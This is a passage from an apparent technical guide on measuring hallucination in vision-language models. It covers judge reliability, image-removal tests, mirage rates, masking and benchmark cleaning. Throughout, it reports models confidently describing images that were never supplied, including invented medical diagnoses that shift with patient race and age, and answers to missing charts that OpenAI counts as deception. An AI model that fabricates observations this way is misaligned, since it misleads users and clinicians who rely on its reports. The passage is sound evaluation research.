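However, the distance also depends on wording. "A pair of white cups sits next to a teapot on a wooden table" makes the same claims as the first sentence of the neutral description in different words. The first sentence of the leading description repeats the neutral one except for the number, so its embedding may well be closer to the neutral one's. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 embedding models on a retrieval task that depended on numbers in the text. Their average accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. The task didn't use image descriptions, but the result is a good reason not to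 rely on embeddings to detect a change from "two" to "three".

Subtracting the noise floor doesn't remove consistent changes in style, such as a formal prompt leading to formal descriptions. Embedding distance is therefore useful for finding pairs of descriptions worth reading, but a small distance doesn't show that the claims stayed the same. If the model's next-token probabilities are available, they can directly show a shift from "two" to "three".

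### Why an error score doesn't identify the cause

Khayatan and colleagues point out that neither CHAIR nor POPE shows whether an error came from misperception, a prior or the prompt. A model can also keep a good score after losing much of the image. Lan and colleagues found that deleting three-quarters of the image tokens lowered POPE accuracy by only about 3% in two models.

To study the causes of hallucination, Rohrbach and colleagues had to train two extra models. One predicted objects from the image alone, and the other predicted the next word from the preceding words alone. For the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", written for an image with no fork, the text-only model ranked "fork" first, while the image-only model's top predictions did not include it. Captioning models that hallucinated more tended to make errors that matched the text-only model's predictions. This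 suggests that they relied more on priors, but a match doesn't prove that priors caused the error in any single caption, because an object can be both likely given the preceding words and easy to misperceive.

The tester can measure how much the prompt contributes by comparing scores across the cells of the crossed design, counting both true and false claims.

### How reliable model judges are

Checking thousands of claims by hand is slow, so testers often use another VLM as a judge. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested four 2026 models as judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. Its benchmark has 4,089 altered outputs covering 40 kinds of error. Of these outputs, 1,726 are text answers about images, and the rest are generated pictures.

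For the text answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a good answer to each question and then inserted a subtle error, such as changing strawberries to raspberries or three dogs to five. People reviewed every altered answer and classed 473 as harmless edits, such as paraphrases, that should not affect the score.

The judges worked in three ways. In single scoring, a judge rated each answer by itself and missed an error if it gave the altered answer the same rating as the original. In pairwise comparison, the judge saw both answers and missed the error if it did not prefer the original. In scoring with a reference, the judge had the original as a guide and missed the error if it gave the altered answer full marks. The table shows the range across judges and instructions for text answers only.

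| Method | Errors missed | Harmless edits that affected the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Single scoring | 25–48% | 50–74% |
| Pairwise comparison | 12–23% | 78–88% |
| Scoring with a reference | 15–22% | 74–83% |

Khan and colleagues also report miss rates above 50%, but only for generated pictures. They recommend pairwise comparison because it misses the fewest errors. However, judges comparing pairs reacted to harmless edits about as often as to real errors (last column). This is a serious problem here because descriptions from two prompts nearly always differ in wording, so a judge's preference for one is weak evidence that the other contains an error. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest pairwise miss rate, but it had also written the original answers and may have favored its own phrasing.

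More reasoning improved single scoring of text answers but generally made pairwise comparison worse. Judges also sometimes mentioned an error in their explanation without lowering the score. Asking for a verdict on each claim would at least prevent this, since there would be no overall score. Khan and colleagues did not test claim-by-claim checking, so their miss rates may not apply to it.

Labeling the type of error is also hard. Mickus and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B (2025) assign one of six labels, including "none", to answers from five open-weight models. Its label matched the label from at least one of three annotators for only 46% to 57% of the answers, depending on the model that wrote them.

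### Checking a judge against people

To check a judge, two or three people label a sample of claims independently, without seeing the judge's verdicts or knowing which prompt produced each claim. The sample should include every condition and every type of claim. Plain percentage agreement can mislead: if 5% of claims are false, a judge that marks everything "supported" agrees with people 95% of the time. The useful figures are the share s of false claims that the judge catches and the share f of true claims that it wrongly rejects. If the real share of false claims is q, the judge will report

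s × q + f × (1 − q).

Suppose 4% of the descriptions of image A give a false count under the neutral prompt and 60% do under the leading prompt. Suppose also that the judge flags 85% of the descriptions with a false count (s) and 5% of those without one (f). It will then flag about 8% of the neutral descriptions and 53% of the leading ones, which shrinks the prompt effect from 56 points to 45. If s and f are the same under both prompts, dividing the measured effect by s − f recovers the 56 points. But if the judge catches only half of the false counts under the leading prompt, it will flag 32% of those descriptions, and the measured effect falls to 24 points. The tester therefore needs to estimate s and f separately for each prompt.

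False claims may be rare in some conditions. A random sample of 200 neutral descriptions would contain only about eight false counts, too few to estimate s. The tester can create more false counts by changing "two" to "three" in correct descriptions, as Khan and colleagues did with their answers. The tester can also add paraphrases to check for false alarms.

A judge might do worse under the leading prompt because it is also a VLM. Khan and colleagues gave their judges the original prompt along with the image and the answer, which is common practice. A judge given "Describe the three cups in this image" receives the same false suggestion as the model it is judging, and Khayatan and colleagues showed that VLMs often accept such suggestions. The judge may then approve the errors the test is meant to count. Khan and colleagues did not measure this effect, but a tester can measure it by having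 the judge check the same claims with and without the prompt.

The safer default is to give the judge only the image and the claim, after a separate step has replaced words such as "they" with what they refer to. A claim such as "There are three cups" still suggests an answer to the judge, so for counts the tester can ask "How many cups are there?" and compare the judge's answer with the claim. Hiding the prompt doesn't remove priors that the judge shares with the model, such as expecting a dog to have four legs, so people should check more of the claims about unusual pictures.

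## Removing the image

Image ablation means removing, blanking or degrading all or part of an image to see whether the output changes. Removing the whole image is the simplest kind, and the largest change a tester can make. Anything the model then writes about the cups must come from the prompt or from its priors.

Before VLMs, researchers in visual question answering compared their systems with question-only baselines, which were trained on questions and answers without the pictures. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2017 and 2018 in which models often relied on language priors and quirks of the dataset. A question-only baseline measures how well the text predicts the answers. Removing the picture from a trained VLM's input measures something slightly different, because the result also depends on whether the model answers at all.

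### The procedure and its controls

1. Run the prompt with its image, several times.
2. Remove the image, change nothing else, and run the prompt again in new conversations.
3. Sort the outputs into those that describe a picture, those that point out the missing picture, and empty ones.
4. Repeat with the substitutes in the table below.
5. Compare the claims across conditions.

| Input | What it controls for |
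|---|---|
| No image | What the prompt and the priors produce without any picture |
| Blank image | The presence of image tokens, which a blank picture keeps in the input |
| Random noise | The uniformity of a blank picture, which might be easy to recognize |
| Unrelated image of another kind | Whether any real picture is enough to get an answer |
| Unrelated image of the same kind | Whether the answer depends on this picture or only on its type |
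| No image, and a prompt that admits it | The false suggestion that there is a picture |

Empty outputs need their own category because they may not be refusals. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from 4,751 questions, and GPT-5.5 (2026) returned nothing for 79% of them. It also returned nothing for 38% of the questions that came with their images.

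In the cup example, the tester can add a no-image cell for each prompt. Suppose "three cups" appears in 80% of the outputs for the leading prompt with no image, 60% with image A (two cups), and 98% with image B (three cups). Image A then lowers the share by 20 points, and image B raises it by 18. The neutral prompt is less informative without an image, because a model that invents a picture in response to "Describe this image" could invent any scene. A low share for "three cups" may only mean that the model seldom invents cups.

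Unrelated images also imitate real faults, such as an agent receiving an old screenshot. Ahmed and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) on 1,000 questions from ten benchmarks. The model answered as if the picture supported the question for 73.9% of black images, 37.5% of unrelated images of the same kind and 23.7% of unrelated images of another kind. The rate was highest for black images, even though they are the easiest to recognize as useless. An unrelated picture gives the model something real to describe, and the scoring did not count an accurate description of the wrong picture as an error.

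That scoring used a judge model that was given a caption of the picture the tested model had received. A simpler judge, given only the response, can't distinguish an accurate description of the wrong picture from an invented one. Across the ten base models in the study, the first judge gave error rates of 45% to 88% and the second gave 70% to 98%. Even the first judge was too strict, since only about 60% of the responses it flagged were real errors according to human labels.

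### Phantom-0 and the mirage rate

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, use the term "mirage" for a confident description of an image that isn't there. The mirage rate is the share of questions about a missing image that a model answers as if it had seen the image. To measure it, they wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, including X-rays, handwriting, birds and satellite images. A typical question is "What is the license plate number shown?" The models received the questions with no images and no system prompt.

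GPT-5 then judged each response, counting it as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025, and their mirage rates averaged more than 60%. Gemini 3 Pro gave the license plate as BYR 3342, from Texas, and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue was on a slide that had not been provided, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, each with anatomical details that fit its answer. Because the questions are open-ended, these results are closer to free-form description than most benchmark scores are.

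Small additions to the prompt raised the rate further. Most models had mirage rates of 90% to 100% when the prompt included the instruction "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", which resembles common evaluation prompts. A line stating that the message had one attachment also raised the rate. The companies' chat apps acknowledged the missing picture more often than the models did when accessed directly, but adding the attachment line removed most of that advantage. The mirage rate therefore partly measures prompt sensitivity. Every Phantom-0 question presupposes a picture, much as HalluScope's question about the logo presupposes a cap.

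Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" and refusals to diagnose were among the most common results, but diseases, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment, were more common in total. The prompt's request for a "final diagnosis" may have contributed to this. In response to a Phantom-0 question about whether a missing chest X-ray showed anything abnormal, GPT-5 reported that it didn't.

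Models from 2026 still have the problem. Miah and colleagues gave 14 VLMs questions with the right image, an unrelated image of the same kind, an unrelated image of another kind, or a black image. They report mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% of all inputs. A quarter of those inputs had the right image, so the highest possible rate was 75%. Counting only the black and unrelated images, the rate was 76% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 97% for GPT-5.4. These figures come from a judge that read only the responses, so they include some accurate descriptions of the unrelated images.

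### OpenAI's missing charts

OpenAI has run a similar test by removing all the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. It counts an attempt to answer as deception and reports the results in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The first two figures below are from the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and the others from the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2. All four models reason before answering.

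| Model | Deception rate, missing charts | With lenient output rules |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 87% | Not reported |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 9% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 88.8% | 54% |

GPT-5's low rate came after OpenAI trained the model to avoid this fault. It removed important content, such as images, from training tasks and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete them. That may be why GPT-5 did so much better here than the models did on Phantom-0, although the questions and scoring also differed.

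OpenAI partly attributes the rise for GPT-5.2 to strict output rules in some prompts, such as "Only output an integer". GPT-5.2 tended to follow these rules, which leave no way to report that the chart is missing. The lenient version lowered GPT-5.2's rate by 35 points to 54%, which supports this explanation. But 54% is still well above GPT-5.1's rate, and strict rules made no difference to GPT-5.1. They also can't explain why GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5.

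Ahmed and colleagues found that output rules had a similar effect in an open-weight model. Telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly doubled its mirage rate on blank and unrelated images, from 44.7% to 89.9%. A tester who asks for one-word answers should therefore run a version of the prompt that explicitly allows the model to decline.

The GPT-5.2 figures are the latest available for this test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) instead estimates how often the model is deceptive in a sample of conversations resembling ordinary use. The vision tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover only requests that the model should refuse for safety reasons.

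### Hearsay and the effect of who is asking

Removing the image also isolates the effect of a detail in the prompt. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain MRI scan or a skin mole, with no image attached. Twelve versions of each prompt began with a sentence such as "I am a 65-year-old white man," combining two ages, two sexes and three descriptions of race. Another version gave no patient details. Each model answered every version of each prompt 100 times, for a total of 11,700 responses.

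The models invented a diagnosis in 18% of the responses and declined to give one in the other 82%, according to a Carnegie Mellon University article about the study, *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026).

The patient details had large effects. Without them, Claude never gave a diagnosis for the missing mole image, but when told the patient was a 65-year-old white man, it diagnosed melanoma 94% of the time. For 32-year-old Black patients of either sex, GPT-5.4 diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, from 77% of the missing chest X-rays. When it invented a diagnosis from a missing brain scan, the result was meningioma for 98% of the older women and glioma for 69% of the older men.

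Vohra notes that these patterns could come from biased training data or from real differences in how common the diseases are, and that the study can't separate the two. Melanoma is more common in older white men, for example, but very few moles are melanomas, so this difference can't justify a rate of 94%.

To check that this was more than sensitivity to wording, Vohra took the prompt that produced the most inventions for each model and reworded it in three ways. Vohra compared the diagnoses using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets have the same distribution and 1 when they have nothing in common. For Claude, adding the patient details gave a divergence of 0.83, while the rewordings differed from each other by at most 0.08. However, changing "skin mole" to "skin lesion" in the same prompt made Claude decline every time, so three rewordings were evidently too few to show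 how sensitive it was to wording. GPT-5.4 gave nearly the same diagnoses with either word in its most affected skin prompt.

The study also shows that the scoring method can hide mirages. The models had to fill in a form with separate fields for the diagnosis and the reasoning. In 62 of its 94 melanoma responses, Claude acknowledged in the reasoning field that the image was missing but still entered melanoma as the diagnosis. Someone reading the reasoning would count these responses as refusals, while software that reads only the diagnosis field would record melanoma.

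### Why 18% is so much lower than 60%

The 18% is an average over three models with very different rates. By Vohra's figures, GPT-5.4 invented a diagnosis for about half of its patient prompts, Claude for about 4% and Gemini for less than 1%. GPT-5.4's rate is therefore not far below the Phantom-0 average.

The form also made declining easier. The model was asked whether an image was present and could leave the diagnosis empty, an option that Phantom-0 questions don't offer. Vohra warns that the form means the rates can't be compared with those from earlier benchmarks. Results from Miah and colleagues suggest that the effect of such changes can be large. When they asked GPT-5.4 to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank while answering, it accepted only 24% of the black and unrelated images, down from a mirage rate of 97% with the ordinary prompt. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figure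 fell from 76% to 15%. Some of that drop comes from a change in scoring, since the lower figures use the models' own classifications.

The effects of other differences are harder to judge. Vohra tested newer models and counted only diagnoses, while Asadi and colleagues counted any confident answer to a much wider range of questions. But Vohra's prompts stated that there was one attachment, which should have raised the rate. No study has varied these factors one at a time.

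### Benchmark scores without the images

The mirage rate ignores whether the invented answers are correct. For that, Asadi and colleagues define a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%.

A model can have a high mirage rate and a low mirage score if it often invents image details but answers incorrectly. The tests covered Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro (all 2025) on six benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images or video frames. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were near the top.

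These scores include lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with four options each, GPT-5.1 scored 47.9% without images and 76.0% with them, for a mirage score of 63%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing leaves 22.9 points without images and 51 with them, which lowers the mirage score to 45%.

Asadi and colleagues also state that in every case accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them, but two of their own results are exceptions. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% without images and 69% with them, a gain of 37 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical exam questions, it scored 38% without images and gained 40 points with them.

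To test how far text alone could go, they trained a small text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B (2024), on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it outscored all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This question-only baseline shows that the benchmark's text contains strong clues to the answers, but not that the multimodal models used them, since those models had not trained on the same examples for this purpose. The result may also be specific to ReXVQA. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), another audit of chest X-ray models, found that text-only models came close to multimodal ones, but only models that used the image reached the level of radiologists.

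### Telling the model that the image is missing

A tester can also tell the model that there is no picture and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues call this guess mode. In what they call mirage mode, the tester leaves the model to assume there is a picture. GPT-5.1 scored lower in guess mode than in mirage mode on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, scores were higher in mirage mode for 23 of 30 subjects and higher in guess mode for five.

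They conclude that the model works in two ways. In mirage mode, it describes an imaginary picture that fits a likely answer, and may draw on patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when it is told to guess. This is possible, but the results don't establish it, because the guess-mode prompt also asked the model to explain its choice, and a model told to guess may answer less carefully. The experiment covered only one model.

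Either way, guess mode, which benchmark developers often use to find questions that don't need the picture, may miss some that a model can answer in mirage mode. Guess mode is still useful with models that tend to decline to answer, because it shows whether they could have guessed the answer.

### B-Clean

B-Clean is Asadi and colleagues' method for removing guessable questions from a benchmark. Each model in a comparison answers every question without images. If any model gets a question right, B-Clean removes that question for all of them. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this removed about three-quarters of each benchmark.

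| Benchmark | Questions | Left after B-Clean | GPT-5.1 accuracy before | GPT-5.1 accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 1,042 | 240 | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 514 | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 428 | 76.0% | 67.1% |

The ranking of the three models changed on two of the three benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues caution that the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning, and that some guessable questions may remain.

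The method also removes many questions that models answer correctly by luck. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), and adding more guessing models would raise that share. Ahmed and colleagues (2026) applied the same rule to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It flagged 61% of their multiple-choice questions, but random guessing by five models would have flagged 70%.

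The method also lowers the scores of the models used to filter the questions, because it keeps only questions that they all got wrong without images. If one of these models gives the same answer with the image as without it, that answer will be wrong on the cleaned benchmark. This may be why GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Asking each question several times with the options in a different order, and removing it only if a model is right more often than chance, can reduce both problems.

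### What success without the image shows

A correct answer without the image shows that the question is guessable, but not that the model ignores the image when it has one. A model might answer "red" to a question about the color of a stop sign because stop signs are usually red, and still read the color from the picture when there is one. It would take a picture of a blue stop sign to show whether the model reads the color or guesses it. For the same reason, *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats comparing answers with and without the image as only a proxy for whether the model used it.

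Training gives a reason to suspect that some models do ignore images. Ahmed and colleagues compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that sees only the question. The difference in their training loss is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

where A is the answer, Q the question and V the image. H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer, and I is the information that the image adds once the question is known. This difference is how much training rewards using the image, and it is small when the text nearly settles the answer. But the same argument also explains why a model might invent pictures without ignoring real ones. Ordinary training data contains no questions with missing images, so nothing in training determines what the model should do when it gets one.

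In one experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-7B received extra training on questions with the right images. Its accuracy with images rose from 49.0% to 56.2%, while its mirage rate on blank and unrelated images rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. The model had become more likely to answer regardless of the image it received, but no less accurate on questions about real pictures. When the extra training also included blank and unrelated images, along with examples of declining, the mirage rate fell to 6.1%. However, the model then declined 22.2% of questions that had the right image, up from 1.6%.

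To test whether a model uses the images, the tester has to compare its answers image by image, because the overall distribution of answers can be the same with and without them. Suppose 30% of a set of X-rays show a fracture. A model that reads every X-ray correctly answers "yes" 30% of the time, and so does a model that has no X-rays and guesses "yes" at the usual rate. Asadi and colleagues write that they do not claim models never use images, but they also argue that if a model's answers to a type of question have much the same distribution with and without images, it is by definition not grounding them in the images, which doesn't follow.

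Removing the image lowers accuracy much more on some benchmarks than on others. In *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models from the InternVL3, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL families, all from 2025. The table gives average accuracy for five of their nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | College-level questions | 46.5% | 42.7% |
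| CLEVR | Questions about simple 3D shapes | 88.8% | 38.2% |
| InfoVQA | Questions about infographics | 66.0% | 16.9% |
| CountBench | Counting objects | 78.6% | 9.5% |
| RefCOCO | Writing a caption for a marked region | 73.5% | 1.6% |

Models can often answer knowledge questions from the text alone, but they usually need the image to give a count or a caption. Of these tests, RefCOCO is the closest to free-form description, and the models depended on the image almost completely for it. Without images, accuracy also collapsed on the questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, and on POPE it is close to the 50% expected from guessing. On such tests, the models must be using the image for most of the answers they get right.

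The effect of removing the image depends on the model as well as the benchmark. On MMMU, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell by about a fifth without the image, while InternVL3.5-14B's rose slightly. Fu and colleagues suggest that the InternVL3.5 models memorized some of the answers during training.

A low score without images can also mean that the model correctly declined to answer. The tester should therefore report both how often the model answered and how accurate those answers were. Otherwise, readers may confuse how well a model guesses with how often it guesses. The two can move in opposite directions as models grow. Fu and colleagues found that larger models kept slightly more of their accuracy without images, perhaps because they have stored more knowledge. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, Ahmed and colleagues found that the mirage rate on blank and unrelated images fell with size, from 45% for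 the 7B model to 28% for the 72B model.

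## Blurring or masking part of the image

Removing the whole image shows whether a description depends on the image, but not which part it depends on. The tester can find out by blurring or covering only one region. If the model writes "three cups" because the image shows three, covering one cup should make it write "three" less often, while covering a patch of bare table should make little difference.

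### The procedure

1. Choose a claim and find the region that should decide it. A person or an object detector can draw a box around the object.
2. Trace the object's outline inside the box with a segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to the object.
3. Blur or cover the region.
4. Run the same prompt again, as many times as with the original image.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a control region of the same size and shape elsewhere in the image, and compare the two changes.

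Suppose 92% of the neutral descriptions of image B, which shows three cups, include the word "three". The share falls to 30% when the tester covers one cup, and to 86% when the tester instead covers a patch of table of the same size. Covering the cup lowers the share by 62 points, but 6 of those may come from altering the image rather than from hiding the cup, which leaves a region effect of about 56 points.

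Without the control, the tester could greatly overestimate the effect. In *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning*, Chaturvedi, Nair and colleagues (2025) covered regions of 1,611 pictures that make a visual argument, such as advertisements, and asked for short answers. The table shows how often the answer changed.

| Model | Relevant region covered | Random region covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 74.7% | 58.0% |
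| Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) | 58.8% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision (2024) | 75.7% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 85.7% | 75.5% |

Obscuring the relevant region instead of a random one raises the rate of changed answers by only 10 to 32 points. The rates are high partly because any answer with an embedding similarity below 0.90 to the original counted as changed, which can include rewordings. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that a random region can also contain something relevant. *Draft and Refine with Visual Experts* (2025) reduces that risk by ranking regions by relevance to the question and covering the least relevant ones as the control.

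A model's answer may depend on a region other than the object in the question. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026) searches for regions that change the answer when altered. In one of its examples, the answer depended on a vehicle's shadow rather than the vehicle.

### The Visual Sensitivity Index

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, automated the blur test for questions with mostly short answers. A program takes the main noun phrase from the question, a detector called Grounding DINO looks for a matching box, and a segmentation model traces the outline. The program then blurs the region and measures how far the next-token distribution moves. If P is the distribution with the original image and Q the distribution after the blur, then

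Visual Sensitivity Index = KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) ln[P(w) / Q(w)],

where the sum runs over possible next tokens w. Zhang uses the 50 most likely.

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler. For each token, the divergence takes the logarithm of its probability before the blur divided by its probability after. It then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the token's probability before the blur. The result is 0 if the blur changes nothing, and it has no upper limit. Suppose the model gives "three" a probability of 90% and "two" the other 10%. If the blur lowers "three" to 78%, the index is about 0.05. If it swaps the two probabilities, the index is about 1.76, even though the model's uncertainty is unchanged. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) gives this as the reason to use KL divergence rather than a change in uncertainty.

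The index can also be large when only the wording changes. *SCOPD* (2026) found high KL values at points where two versions of a model differed in capitalization or phrasing. In a free-form description, a switch from "Two cups" to "A pair of cups" would raise the index without changing the claim.

Zhang tested six open-weight models: LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023), LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Idefics3-8B (both 2024), and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B (all 2025). The questions came from POPE, MMVP (which asks about basic visual details) and HallusionBench (which includes many charts and diagrams). The index was below 0.05 for 40% to 97% of the questions, depending on the model and benchmark. The next table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on 200 questions from POPE and MMVP.

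| Change to the image | Median index | Questions below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the region | 0.09 | 41.5% |
| Cover the region | 0.09 | 42.0% |
| Blur the whole image | 2.78 | 6.0% |

The last row shows that the model nearly always uses the image in some way. But blurring the whole image changes far more pixels than blurring one region, so it is not a fair control. Blurring a region of the same size elsewhere in the image would be better.

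Blurring can affect the model's answer even when the index is below 0.05. If the blur lowers the probability of "yes" from 99% to 92%, the index is only about 0.05, even though "no" has become eight times as likely. Zhang found no natural gap between sensitive and insensitive questions, so the cutoff is a convention. With a cutoff of 0.01, the first row of the table would show 24.5%.

### Do the models ignore the same questions?

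Zhang ranked the questions by index for each model and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. The correlation averaged 0.40 over all pairs of models (0.55 on POPE, 0.34 on MMVP and 0.32 on HallusionBench). Zhang concludes that insensitivity is a property of the questions and images rather than of particular models, and suggests that similar pretraining causes it.

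Half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, which could explain some of this agreement more simply. If there is no spoon in the picture, the correct answer stays "no" whatever the tester blurs. Zhang's program should have found no box for these questions and blurred the whole image, but it did so for fewer than 3% of the POPE questions. If the sample kept POPE's even split, the detector must have drawn boxes around something else for nearly all the absent objects. It would then be correct for every model to be insensitive to the same questions. Calculating the correlation only for questions about present objects would test this.

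The error rates also suggest that many unchanged answers are harmless. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% wrong in the fifth of questions with the lowest sensitivity index and none wrong in the highest fifth. Errors were more common where sensitivity was low, but most of those answers were still right. On MMVP the relationship reversed, with 15% wrong in the lowest fifth and 25% in the highest.

Another problem is that Qwen2.5-VL-7B repeated a meaningless token on 67% of the POPE questions, and Qwen3-VL-8B did so on 28%. Zhang excluded these outputs from the accuracy figures but kept the questions in the sensitivity figures. A model that is about to repeat the same token whatever the image shows would appear insensitive to it for a reason unrelated to how the model processes images.

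### What the vision encoder registers

An insensitive answer could mean that the vision encoder didn't detect the blur, or that it did but the language model's answer didn't change. To distinguish these, Zhang trained a separate linear probe for each of the six models' encoders. Each probe is a simple classifier that uses the encoder's output to predict whether an image was blurred. The test used the 83 images for which Qwen3-VL-8B had an index below 0.05.

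The probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The most likely next token changed for only 2% to 11% of the same images. On images with a high index, probe accuracy was 86% to 91%, and the most likely next token changed more often. Zhang concludes that the encoder carries the information but the language model often doesn't use it.

The results don't establish this, because the probes detect the blur and not the object. An encoder's output can indicate a smooth patch in a sharp photograph without containing information that helps answer the question. If the question is about an absent spoon, detecting the blur should not change the answer. A better probe would predict the answer to the question from the encoder's output, before and after the blur.

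Zhang also subtracts the share of changed tokens from the probe accuracy and reports a gap of 66 to 71 points. These quantities are not on the same scale, because a probe that detected nothing would still be right half the time, giving a gap of 50 points if no tokens changed. Only 2% of Qwen3-VL-8B's tokens changed, partly because the images were chosen for having little effect on that model.

### Dropping image tokens and damaging whole images

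Lan and colleagues altered the image in several ways, mainly on 300 POPE questions. When they randomly deleted 75% of the image tokens, Qwen3-VL-4B (2025) and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost about 3% in accuracy, as mentioned earlier. Accuracy didn't fall steadily for Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B (both 2025) as more tokens were deleted, and both models did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens missing.

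Deleting tokens at random is a weak way to hide an object. If each token has a 75% chance of being deleted, an object that covers 20 tokens keeps at least one of them 99.7% of the time (1 − 0.75²⁰), and one may be enough to answer a yes-or-no question about whether the object is present. The remaining tokens also contain information from their neighbors. The result is good evidence that the tokens are redundant for this task, but it is weak evidence about whether the model uses the object.

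Lan and colleagues also blacked out three-quarters of each image. Seven models still scored 76% to 81% on POPE, down from 94% to 98%. When they blacked out the entire image, a condition they call "no image", accuracy fell to between 50% and 57%, close to chance.

These averages combine very different results for absent and present objects. In a version that also allowed the answer "unknown", Qwen3-VL-8B still correctly rejected 96% of the absent objects when three-quarters of the picture was black, but it recognized only 58% of the present ones. Lan and colleagues found that most of the models answered "no" to every or nearly every question when the picture was entirely black. That gives 50% accuracy without any guessing, and "no" is arguably the right answer, since a black picture shows no objects. On A-OKVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark with four options, the models still scored 38% to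 51% with black pictures. That is above the 25% expected from guessing, although Lan and colleagues call it near chance too.

### Covering or replacing the object

For 117 questions about a single object that was present, Lan and colleagues made three altered versions of the picture. In the first, they blacked out only the object's pixels. In the second, they blacked out the whole box around it. In the third, an image-editing model replaced the object with an unrelated one, and people checked the result. The table shows how often the models said the original object was in the picture.

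| Model | Original | Object blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B (2025) | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B (2025) | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| InternVL3-8B (2025) | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B (2025) | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Molmo-7B (2024) | 94% | 67% | 46% | Not reported |

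Blacking out an object's pixels can leave it recognizable, although Lan and colleagues describe this as removing the object completely. For example, a black patch in the shape of a baseball bat, held by a batter, still looks like a bat. The box hides the outline, and "yes" became less common for every model. But the box also hides some of the surroundings, so the difference between these columns doesn't separate the effect of hiding the outline from the effect of hiding the surroundings. *MGOE* (2026) makes the same point about masks in 3D reconstruction.

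When a black box covers the object, "yes" can still be a sensible guess about what is behind it. Replacing the object instead leaves nothing hidden to guess about, and the rate of "yes" answers fell further in all six models tested, from 84% to 34% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The models were therefore much better at following the image than the results with black masks suggested. But the remaining "yes" answers are errors, and they are too common to dismiss.

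A model can also lose much of its confidence without changing its one-word answer. Lan and colleagues measured the decision margin, log p(yes) − log p(no), for 149 questions about objects present in the image.

| Condition | Average margin | Equivalent odds of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.56 | 96 to 1 |
| Object blacked out | 2.20 | 9 to 1 |
| Box blacked out | 1.14 | 3 to 1 |
| Object replaced | 1.05 | 3 to 1 |
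| Black picture | −0.14 | Slightly below even |

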